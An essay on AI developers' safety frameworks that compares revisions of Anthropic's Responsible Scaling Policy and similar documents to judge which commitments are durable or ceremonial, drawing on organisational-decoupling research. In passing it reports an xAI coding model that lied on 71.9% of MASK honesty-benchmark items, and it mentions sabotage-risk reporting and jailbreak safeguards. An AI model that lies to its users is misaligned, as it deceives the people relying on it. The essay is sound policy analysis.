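# Telling durable from ceremonial AI safety commitments by their text history

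## The documents, and what it means for a commitment to be durable or ceremonial

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents promising to test those models for danger and to hold back any model that is too dangerous for the protections around it. Most of these promises are voluntary, and the companies rewrite them often. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has issued nine versions of its main safety policy since September 2023. An outsider can compare two versions to see whether the company retained, loosened or dropped a promise.

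How much we can learn from that record depends on whether the wording of a promise survives and whether the promise changes what the company does when keeping it is expensive. These two questions are easily confused.

### The kinds of document

A *safety framework* is a company's standing policy on catastrophic risk from its models. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each company writes its own and can rewrite it, although California and the European Union now attach some legal duties to revisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. Anthropic also promises to publish each new version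 by the day it takes effect and to log what changed.

A *model specification* describes how a company's models should behave, while a framework describes what the company itself will do. Examples of specifications are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The company writes and revises its specification, as it does its framework, and uses the specification to shape the model.

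A *usage policy* sets rules for customers. Anthropic's forbids using its models to spread misinformation, incite violence or commit fraud. The company can change such rules whenever a new misuse worries it. In the product notice *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, it announced a change covering the search for new ways to break widely used cryptography.

*Pledges to governments* differ from all of these because several companies sign one text, and no signatory can edit it alone. In an early example, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023, as the law firm Slaughter and May reported at the time.

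### From Anthropic's first policy to twelve frameworks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first one, Anthropic's, appeared that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Sixteen organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and to set out a process for handling any model that reached one. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all"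 if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. They also expected their approaches to change, and promised to publish any changes and explain them.

Four more companies signed later. By March 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

### The if-then form

The central commitments in most frameworks are conditional. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have a certain safeguard in place or else pause or delay. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a typical example, which METR reproduces. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. At the higher "Critical"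 threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

In December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. All twelve had provisions for updating the policy.

A *trigger* is the event or test result that makes a commitment fall due, and the company itself usually decides whether it has occurred. One of Anthropic's triggers concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. Anthropic reworded this trigger in April 2026 and again in July, remarking that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". On 10 November it declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic had written a day earlier that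 its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because the declaration rested on what the company expected of future models. But they show how much judgment is needed to apply a trigger that looks numerical.

An *escape clause* lets a company relax a commitment. OpenAI announced one in April 2025, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including a public acknowledgement and an assessment that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism. Anthropic now gets a similar result by making rivals' conduct part of the trigger for its commitment. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if it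 has strong evidence that all the competitors at that level have strong protections and its own are weaker. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds.

### How companies account for changes

A *revision account* is a company's published statement of what it changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected 43 framework versions from the twelve developers and found four practices across nineteen pairs of successive versions. Five pairs, all Anthropic's, came with a *redline*, a marked-up copy that shows every textual change. Six came with an itemised changelog and four with a prose announcement. The remaining four, all xAI's, had no revision account.

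A redline shows every edit, but it marks a corrected comma and a deleted duty the same way. Zhu therefore counts only *material changes*, which are changes to a commitment's scope, its trigger, the actor responsible, the strength of the obligation (from "must" down to "may"), what the company discloses, or the consequence that follows. A material change that the company's account does not identify is a *silent revision*. Some edits are even harder to trace. Developers replaced nine files under the same web address or version label, so two readers could hold different texts with the same name.

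A commitment can also leave a framework without disappearing, which Zhu calls *relocation*. Zhu cites Anthropic, which moved its security-audit commitments into a separate compliance document when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Someone who compared only the two versions of the policy would mistake the move for a deletion.

### Wording and conduct

A commitment is *durable* if its wording does not weaken from one version to the next. It is *load-bearing* if it changes what the company does when keeping it means giving something up. A *ceremonial* commitment is visible to outsiders but does not affect what the company does. Sociologists call this gap between policy and practice decoupling. Anyone with two versions of the text can check whether a commitment is durable, but checking whether it is load-bearing requires knowing about decisions that companies mostly make in private.

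The two properties are independent, which gives four combinations. The examples below are imperfect, and the top left cell was the hardest to fill.

| | Wording survives | Company weakens or removes the wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Changes conduct at a cost** | Anthropic's promise to report on sabotage risk | Anthropic's three-month testing interval |
| **Does not change conduct** | The Seoul pledge to publish a framework, for some signatories | Anthropic's sixfold testing buffer, in one domain |

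When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the risk of sabotage by each later model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below the threshold at which its policy required such an analysis, but it published the report anyway, citing the promise (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it made regular risk reports a standing requirement, which is still in version 3.4 of the policy. The commitment therefore lasted and produced something, but keeping it took only staff time and disclosure, a much smaller sacrifice than withholding a product.

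Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. The company finished one round three days late, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. It explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. By that account, Anthropic loosened the rule because it was affecting how people worked.

In the same revision, Anthropic dropped a second number. The first policy had called for a sixfold buffer in scale between current models and a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on rough predictions because its techniques could not support confident ones. The new version called only for informal estimates. Nothing suggests that Anthropic wrote the buffer for show, but a rule can be ceremonial in effect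 because nobody knows how to carry it out, as this one was in that domain.

A redline of that revision would show much the same change in both places, with a looser requirement replacing a specific number. Readers can tell the two cases apart because Anthropic chose to publish a review of its own compliance alongside the new version.

The Seoul text is a fair candidate for a commitment that survived and changed little. The only update recorded on the UK government's page (2024) added signatories, in February 2025. Yet METR's December 2025 list of frameworks covers only ten of the original sixteen signatories. METR had earlier noted similar documents from IBM and Samsung, which leaves Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Unless METR overlooked their documents, these four missed the deadline while the text of the pledge stayed the same. Similarly, four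 developers agreed at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park to open their systems to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not yet given the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Only six months had passed by then, too little time to tell whether those companies were slow or unwilling.

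Companies can also act with caution where no wording obliges them to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. In Version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as its latest on 2 December, the company firmly promises to delay only in the two situations involving competitors. It wrote that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations, but nobody could have predicted the decision with any confidence from that phrase.

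### Why survival and deletion are both ambiguous

Many commitments cannot go into the table because the situations they cover have never arisen. The most serious promise in the Seoul text, not to develop or deploy a model at all, applies only when a company concludes that it cannot bring a risk below its own threshold. A company that never reaches that conclusion can leave the sentence in place for years without giving anything up, and the sentence's text history would look exactly like that of a promise kept under pressure.

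A company may delete a commitment for innocent reasons as well as damning ones. In October 2026, Anthropic removed a goal on finding weaknesses in its own safeguards from its public list of safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company removed the goal because it had met it nearly three months early.

In harder cases, the same edit can be read in opposite ways. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the unilateral form of that promise. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, but added that this situation had not yet arisen. A sceptic can conclude that the promise was ceremonial, since Anthropic dropped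 it before having to sacrifice anything to keep it. The deletion can also be read as a sign that the promise had some force, because a company has little reason to delete a sentence unless it expects either to have to obey it or to be embarrassed by breaking it.

Suppose a framework contains 100 commitments, 50 load-bearing and 50 ceremonial. If the company tends to delete the promises that constrain it, 30 load-bearing and 40 ceremonial commitments might survive a revision. A surviving commitment then has a 43% chance of being load-bearing, down from 50% before anyone compared the texts. If 40 load-bearing and 30 ceremonial commitments survive instead, the chance rises to 57%. Survival can therefore be evidence for or against a commitment being load-bearing, depending on how often companies delete each kind. Nobody can work out those rates from the documents without already knowing which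 commitments changed what a company did.

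## The view that weakened wording exposes ceremonial commitments

Many critics of AI companies believe that a company that weakens a commitment just as it becomes burdensome was clearly never going to keep it. The best support for this view comes from sociologists and management researchers, who since the 1970s have studied the gap between what organisations declare and what they do.

### Why organisations adopt rules they do not follow

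Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that much of an organisation's formal structure exists to win legitimacy, rather than to coordinate work as the usual theory held. They offered this to explain why organisations have so many formal policies that their staff do not follow. Schools, hospitals and firms adopt the procedures that the public, the professions and the courts regard as proper, and in return they gain trust and resources, whether or not the procedures work. They gave the example of firms adopting safety programmes as public concern about safety and pollution grew.

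These borrowed rules are too general to fit every piece of work, so following them all to the letter would be inefficient. Checking whether staff follow them would only create a public record of failure. Organisations therefore let their work diverge from their policies, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals, state goals vaguely and collect little data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals promise to treat patients rather than to cure them. Managers also inspect as little as possible, and outsiders such as accreditors and government agencies often cooperate by accepting credentials without further checks.

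Meyer and Rowan expected this behaviour most where outsiders find it hard to judge the product. Safety frameworks are hard to judge because nobody can easily measure how much one has reduced the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Meyer and Rowan did not regard ceremony as fraud, because staff who publicly profess confidence in a policy often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

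The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson extended the idea in his work on organised hypocrisy. Organisations answer to groups that want incompatible things, and they can satisfy one group with talk and another with action. Brunsson suggested that talk can compensate for action, so that a strong public statement makes it easier to do the opposite. An AI company could use a strict policy to reassure worried employees and regulators while giving investors the release schedule they want.

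### Plans that companies announced and did not carry out

Meyer and Rowan had relied mainly on qualitative research on schools. James Westphal and Edward Zajac looked for decoupling in large samples of American companies, using public records to compare what companies announced with what they later did.

Westphal and Zajac first studied long-term incentive plans, which tie part of a chief executive's pay to several years of company performance. Shareholders wanted these plans, but chief executives had reason to dislike the risk. *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994) examined 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades and found that a substantial number adopted a plan but made little or no use of it. This happened more often where the chief executive was powerful or the company had been doing badly. Early adopters were more likely to make real use of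 their plans, while later ones may have been seeking legitimacy. If AI companies behave similarly, we should be more suspicious of frameworks written after rivals had theirs than of the first few.

Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, then asked how investors reacted. In a sample of more than 400 corporations over ten years, 52% of adoptions were symbolic, meaning the company did not implement the plan. Over a two-day window around the announcement, shares rose about 2.1% more than expected in these companies and about 1.9% more than expected in companies that did implement their plans. The market reaction was still positive a year later in both groups. Symbolic plans also seemed to prevent more substantive reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board.

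The third study concerned share repurchase plans, which state how many of its own shares a company may buy back but set no date. In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), Westphal and Zajac followed 412 companies, which adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. In an average year with a plan outstanding, a company bought only 9% of the shares available under it. A company bought less if its chief executive had more power over the board, if its directors also sat on the boards of companies that had left plans unfulfilled, or if it had left an earlier incentive plan unused.

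The chief executive's power had a statistically detectable but small effect. In the study's main estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in that power lowered the yearly figure by about 0.4 percentage points. A plan with no deadline is also closer to a permission than a promise, so some of the shortfall may reflect ordinary financial judgment, although the study controlled for cash flow and stock returns.

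These studies are good evidence that large companies often announce things they do not do, and that investors reward them anyway. They are much weaker evidence that wording reveals which promises are empty. In the 1998 study, I calculate from the reported shares that 52% of symbolic adopters and 46% of companies that followed through explained their plan as a way to align the chief executive's interests with those of shareholders. This language was therefore nearly useless for telling the two groups apart. The predictors of non-implementation were outside the text: who controlled the board, whom the directors knew and what the company had done before. Because the researchers studied plans as companies first announced them, their results do not show whether companies later rewrite their empty promises or leave them unchanged.

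### What decoupling would look like in successive versions

A company can also follow its policy faithfully without advancing the policy's goal. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that researchers had concentrated on gaps between policy and practice while this gap between means and ends had become more common and more consequential. They expected such organisations to grow more complex, reform themselves perpetually and divert resources from their core goals.

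Wijen's *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, a paper on voluntary sustainability standards, adds that this kind of gap is common where practices, causes and results are hard to observe. Catastrophic risk from AI fits that description. A developer could run every test its framework requires without anyone knowing whether the tests would detect a dangerous model.

None of these authors wrote about the revision of AI policies, but their arguments bear on it. A company that does not intend to follow its policy has no reason to edit it while the trigger is far off, because the wording earns approval and does not yet require any action. Once a model approaches the threshold, outsiders can compare the text with the company's conduct. The company can avoid an embarrassing comparison by loosening the text beforehand. If companies do this, loosening should cluster shortly before triggers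 are reached.

Such a company would also want outsiders to notice its new promises more than the ones it dropped, so its announcements should emphasize additions. Zhu gives an example from Google DeepMind, which had used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate to illustrate a dangerous acceleration in AI research. It replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

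If a company follows its safety procedures but the procedures do not serve their goal, the text of its commitments should change in a different way. The company has no need to cut procedures that staff already carry out, and may well add more. Successive versions would gain assessments, reports and committees, while the clauses on what must happen after a bad result became vaguer. This pattern is harder to spot, because anyone who counted added and removed duties would score the revision as an improvement.

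### Gaps without a motive

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a less suspicious explanation of how organisations depart from their own standards. She studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In a large organisation, specialists see their own part of the work, and nobody sees how small departures from the standards add up, even when no one is hiding anything. Vaughan called this structural secrecy.

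When a company revises its safety framework, the people who write the changelog know which changes they meant to make and may miss the rest. Zhu points out that this should leave gaps in the changelog, but doesn't explain why the gaps would favour the company. Zhu found that companies left weakened commitments out of their accounts more often than strengthened ones, which fits decoupling better than structural secrecy. But many accounts mentioned a general theme without identifying the individual commitments that had changed, which Zhu considers a good fit for structural secrecy.

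Changelogs' tendency to announce additions more than removals is weaker evidence of decoupling than it first appears. Zhu declines to infer intent, because people who write changelogs may be enthusiastic about the new measures they have built and fill announcements with them, without wishing to conceal the removals. Timing would better distinguish decoupling from specialisation, since specialisation gives no obvious reason for unannounced loosening to cluster just before a trigger.

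Motives are hard to establish even from inside a company. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies facing identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. Critics can call a commitment ceremonial without knowing whether the gap was deliberate, but they cannot infer bad faith from weakened wording alone.

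### Critics who apply the view to AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) contains the most prominent recent statement of the view. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as danger thresholds approached. Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and argued that the retreat had undermined safety frameworks generally. The institute advised Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their changes.

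Other findings resemble the gap between means and ends. Several companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines neared in the United States and Europe, but the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. The institute criticized xAI most sharply on this point, finding no procedure that connected a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. Such a threshold could stay in the text through every revision without constraining a release.

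The Future of Life Institute also doubted the companies' newer calls for restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. None promised to stop first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger or end a pause. These calls resemble one of the ways Meyer and Rowan said an organisation can cope with rules that do not fit its work, which is to promise future reform. They thought this only a partial solution, because it concedes that the present arrangements are inadequate.

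Anyone can check against the documents that the companies changed their pause pledges, but the panel's verdict on the damage this did rests on expert judgment. The experts chose their own weights and kept their individual grades confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panellists share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies whose models others can download and modify.

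The grades are also less harsh than the language. Anthropic received a B- for its safety framework, the highest mark in that category, while DeepSeek and Mistral received Fs and were advised to publish a full framework. The reviewers evidently thought a weakened framework was better than none.

The Midas Project is a non-profit that logs changes to AI companies' policies. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sorts the failures it found into evading, ignoring and changing the rules. OpenAI is one of the companies accused of evasion. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had classified as "High" for cybersecurity capability. The classification appeared to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour by the model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously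 over long periods.

Gallagher's example of ignoring the rules is xAI, which in August 2025 set a 50% limit on how often a deployable model could lie on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the benchmark, arguing that the limit did not apply to models designed for coding. Anthropic instead changed its rules, giving up its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026.

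This classification is a problem for anyone who hopes to catch ceremonial commitments by comparing versions. In the OpenAI and xAI cases, the disputed sentence was in force when the company made the disputed release, so comparing versions up to that point would have flagged neither company's rule. Such a comparison would catch only Anthropic, whose case Gallagher calls the most important of the group, not the worst.

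Gallagher also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024, well before these events, that responsible scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Training a leading model is so expensive, they argued, that developers depend on investors and computing providers, who will not tolerate commitments that reduce returns. Even a company that began with safety in mind must therefore behave much like a profit-maximiser to stay at the frontier.

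### Does weakening show that a promise was ceremonial?

Hermle and Leicht expected companies to discard commitments that became inconvenient. That differs from claiming the commitments never mattered, because a purely ceremonial promise is not inconvenient, and a company has little reason to rewrite one it can safely ignore.

When the trigger for a promise approaches, a company can keep the promise, break it quietly or rewrite it. In the invented example below, rewriting costs the company $20 million in bad publicity and lost staff, and a breach that outsiders discover costs $500 million.

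| Situation | Cost of keeping the promise | Expected cost of breaking it quietly | Cost of rewriting it | Cheapest course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping it means a long delay; 20% chance of discovery | $100 million | $100 million | $20 million | Rewrite |
| Keeping it means a long delay; 2% chance of discovery | $100 million | $10 million | $20 million | Break it and leave the text alone |
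| Keeping it means a short delay; 20% chance of discovery | $5 million | $100 million | $20 million | Keep it |

The company rewrites the promise only when rewriting costs less than either keeping it or breaking it. A promise weakened for this reason therefore had some force, since outsiders had a reasonable chance of holding the company to it. But the company would have accepted only a limited loss to keep it, such as a $5 million delay but not a $100 million one. A company will keep such a promise only while keeping it costs no more than rewriting it or quietly breaking it.

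So weakening can show that a promise had begun to constrain the company and that the company was unwilling to accept the burden. Critics are right that such a promise would have failed when it mattered most. But they go too far if they conclude that it never affected anything, because it may have changed many earlier decisions where it was easier to keep. The worst behaviour in the table, in the second row, leaves no sign of weakening in the text history.

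Insiders' remarks about Anthropic fit this reading better than the idea that its thresholds were for show. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but a threshold that nobody expected to obey would not have created that pressure. His remark also suggests a way out that the table omits. A company can decide that the trigger has not occurred, which again leaves the wording unchanged. Gallagher argues that the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, which suggests that the rule was too burdensome to keep rather than empty.

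Military work may be a similar case. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had banned military applications but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026 and sought defence partnerships. If the bans had been only for show, the companies could have left them in place and taken the contracts anyway. More likely, the companies followed the bans until military customers became much more tempting, then dropped them.

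The cost comparison is seriously limited because it treats every rewrite as an attempt to avoid a commitment. A conscientious company would also rewrite a rule that was expensive and did nothing for safety. It would often discover the problem as the trigger approached, because that is when staff first try to apply the rule. We would therefore expect loosening just before a trigger both from a company avoiding its promise and from one correcting a mistake. The content of the change is more informative than its timing. Replacing a flawed test with a better one is easier to defend than keeping the test and deleting what must happen when a model fails it.

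Hermle and Leicht's prediction has held up well for the pause pledges, but critics had the most reason to examine those commitments. Taken literally, the prediction implies that companies will discard any voluntary commitment that becomes inconvenient. A fair test would cover every commitment that became inconvenient, but a list compiled from deletions omits the ones that companies kept.

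## The view that revision shows learning and candour

Nobody had written a safety framework before 2023. Anthropic's first one set rules for models that did not yet exist and relied on untried tests. Defenders of the later revisions argue that such a document should change as its authors learn. They add that a company that finds it cannot keep a promise should drop it openly, because leaving it in the text for show misleads everyone who relies on it.

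Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test of this defence, because the company has revised it eight times and explained its reasons at length. Critics care most about the policy's promise to pause.

### How the pause clause changed

Version 1.0 set out levels of capability and the protections each would require, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If the protections for the next level were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that even this version had an exception for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic might loosen its restrictions if, for example, a reckless bad actor was close to causing a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it.

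Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the promise to pause but loosened many of the related requirements. Anthropic relaxed the testing interval and the sixfold buffer. Signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own had previously triggered stronger safeguards, but now led only to more testing. Anthropic also stopped specifying its danger tests in advance and instead required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It replaced a detailed list of ASL-3 safeguards with a description of what the safeguards should achieve. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a reason for each of these changes, for instance that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

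The same revision widened the escape clause. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections and so put the world at serious risk. The other developer no longer had to be a bad actor on the verge of causing a catastrophe. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate. The changelog entry for version 2.0 was supposed to describe the most notable changes, but Anthropic left the wider escape clause out of it, which counts against the claim that its revisions have been candid.

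Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, the month it activated the ASL-3 protections, it narrowed their security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main biological threat came from many users getting round a model's restrictions, and that very few employees could steal a model.

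The promise to pause remained through these changes. Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready, Anthropic could first use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If none were good enough, it would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security met the standard. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to go beyond interim measures.

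Version 3.0 removed this promise on 24 February 2026.

| Version | When Anthropic must pause or delay | When it may go ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (September 2023) | The required safeguards are not ready | An "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | The required safeguards are not ready | A rival creates a serious risk by passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
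| 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic clearly leads and cannot show that the risk is contained, or all its close rivals can show this and its own protections are weaker | All other situations |
| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | As in 3.0 | All other situations, though Anthropic notes that it may still choose to pause |

Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal of the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The old policy required protection against theft by state-backed attackers for the most capable models, while the new one makes this a recommendation to the whole industry.

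Anthropic still makes some promises that do not depend on anyone else. It will maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) and controls on who may bypass them. It also promises an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures, and it will not use employment agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. Williams and Freund stress that version 3.0 lowered none of the protections already in place, but they also note that Anthropic no longer makes clear whether it would pause if it failed to meet even these promises.

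The four later versions made smaller changes in both directions. Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also reworded the threshold for automated AI research more than once. In version 3.0, the test was whether a model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) instead compared the pace of progress with the pace the company would expect if AI were not contributing much to research. Version 3.4 excluded cases in which AI only offset a slowdown from other causes, leaving overall progress level. Anthropic had a reason for each rewording, and the ambiguities were real, but the last change also made the threshold harder to meet as Anthropic was getting close to it.

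### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's official reason was that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also thought the old policy required something the company could not do. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and most people took the policy to mean that the company would then have to protect its models against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The people who wrote the original policy had worked out which safeguards would make the risk low without asking whether a company could build them.

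Karnofsky believed that the pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds was distorting Anthropic's judgment of risk, because the evidence was rarely clear enough to counter it. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the biological risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had written the policy expecting a recognisable line between safe and dangerous models, but for most of a year it could not tell which side of that line its models were on.

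Karnofsky also did not think a pause would alarm governments into acting. He expected it would make Anthropic look deluded in the political climate of early 2026 and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He thought pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances, but he could not describe them precisely enough to commit to pausing.

Critics found a weak point in the argument about rivals, which assumes that the world is safer if cautious developers stay ahead of incautious ones. A developer is cautious because of how it acts, so if Anthropic matches the pace of a reckless competitor, keeping Anthropic in front does less good. The argument works only if Anthropic remains much more careful than its rivals while moving as fast as they do, and after version 3.0 that depends largely on measures it is free to drop.

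Williams and Freund at first had a rather negative view of version 3.0, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it closely. As they saw it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and later used the escape clause. Using the clause would have given the company a reason to claim that its own contribution to the risk was small, even if it wasn't. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise, explain why and offer a replacement.

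Their conclusion depends on how likely the old promise was to produce a pause, and they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. Someone who put the chance at 5% loses little when the promise disappears and might reasonably prefer the new reports that replaced it, but someone who put it at 50% loses a great deal.

Williams and Freund also had reservations. Anthropic would still set its own goals and judge its own progress, and other companies might cite version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their promises without publishing similar reports. They thought Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it released its most capable models. They also argued that if only regulation can solve the problem of careless rivals, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

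### Whether a promise its author can rewrite is a commitment

Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, rejects the idea that Anthropic merely updated a commitment. Habryka argues that if the company's leaders can change the rule whenever they disagree with it, the written thresholds do not commit them to anything, and Anthropic will pause only if they want to at the time. Habryka also recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. If Anthropic had meant to bind itself only when others did the same, it could have written that. Other critics added that people had made career decisions because they believed the promise.

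Karnofsky replied that he had never expected the policy to produce a voluntary pause. He had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and METR's original proposal suggested an escape clause for use if careless developers rushed ahead. The aims were to push companies to work on safeguards, to try out rules that governments might later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. Karnofsky had always assumed that a first attempt would change drastically. He asked the critics for specific examples of who had promised what, and said he had seen few. But he wished the first version had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

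The documents support part of each account. There was an escape clause from the beginning, so a careful reader could have known that the promise had limits. But version 2.2 opened with a flat commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and the escape clause was in the seventeenth footnote, on page 13. Most readers would have formed the impression that Habryka describes. Williams and Freund, who are much more sympathetic to Anthropic, agree that the company let people believe the promise was binding.

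Karnofsky's best answer is that Anthropic could not rewrite the policy at will. He began arguing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year. A rule that takes a year to undo protects against a hasty decision, such as one made the week before a rival's launch. It protects much less against a burden the company can foresee. Anthropic's leaders thought they might cross the next thresholds within two years, which gave them enough time to change the rule first.

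### Promises that run ahead of practice

Research on corporate responsibility suggests that a promise can have an effect even if its author can rewrite it, contrary to what Habryka's argument implies. In 2013 the Danish scholars Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued that a gap between a company's words and its actions can be useful. They used the term "aspirational talk" for statements about ideals and intentions that the company has not yet achieved. Brunsson had suggested that talk can take the place of action, but Christensen and colleagues pointed out that it can also encourage action. Once a company announces an ideal, its staff and outsiders can expect it to live up to that ideal and complain when it does not. This was a theoretical argument, so it does not show how often companies' actions catch up with their words.

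Karnofsky's account of Anthropic includes an example of each outcome. He credits the policy with making Claude much harder to *jailbreak*, or trick into helping with biological weapons. This work needed engineers, customer support staff and outside companies that sell access to the models, many of whom had other priorities. The policy gave them a common target. The Responsible Scaling Officer kept track of decisions that might affect it, and when someone proposed weakening the protections, colleagues would object that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report.

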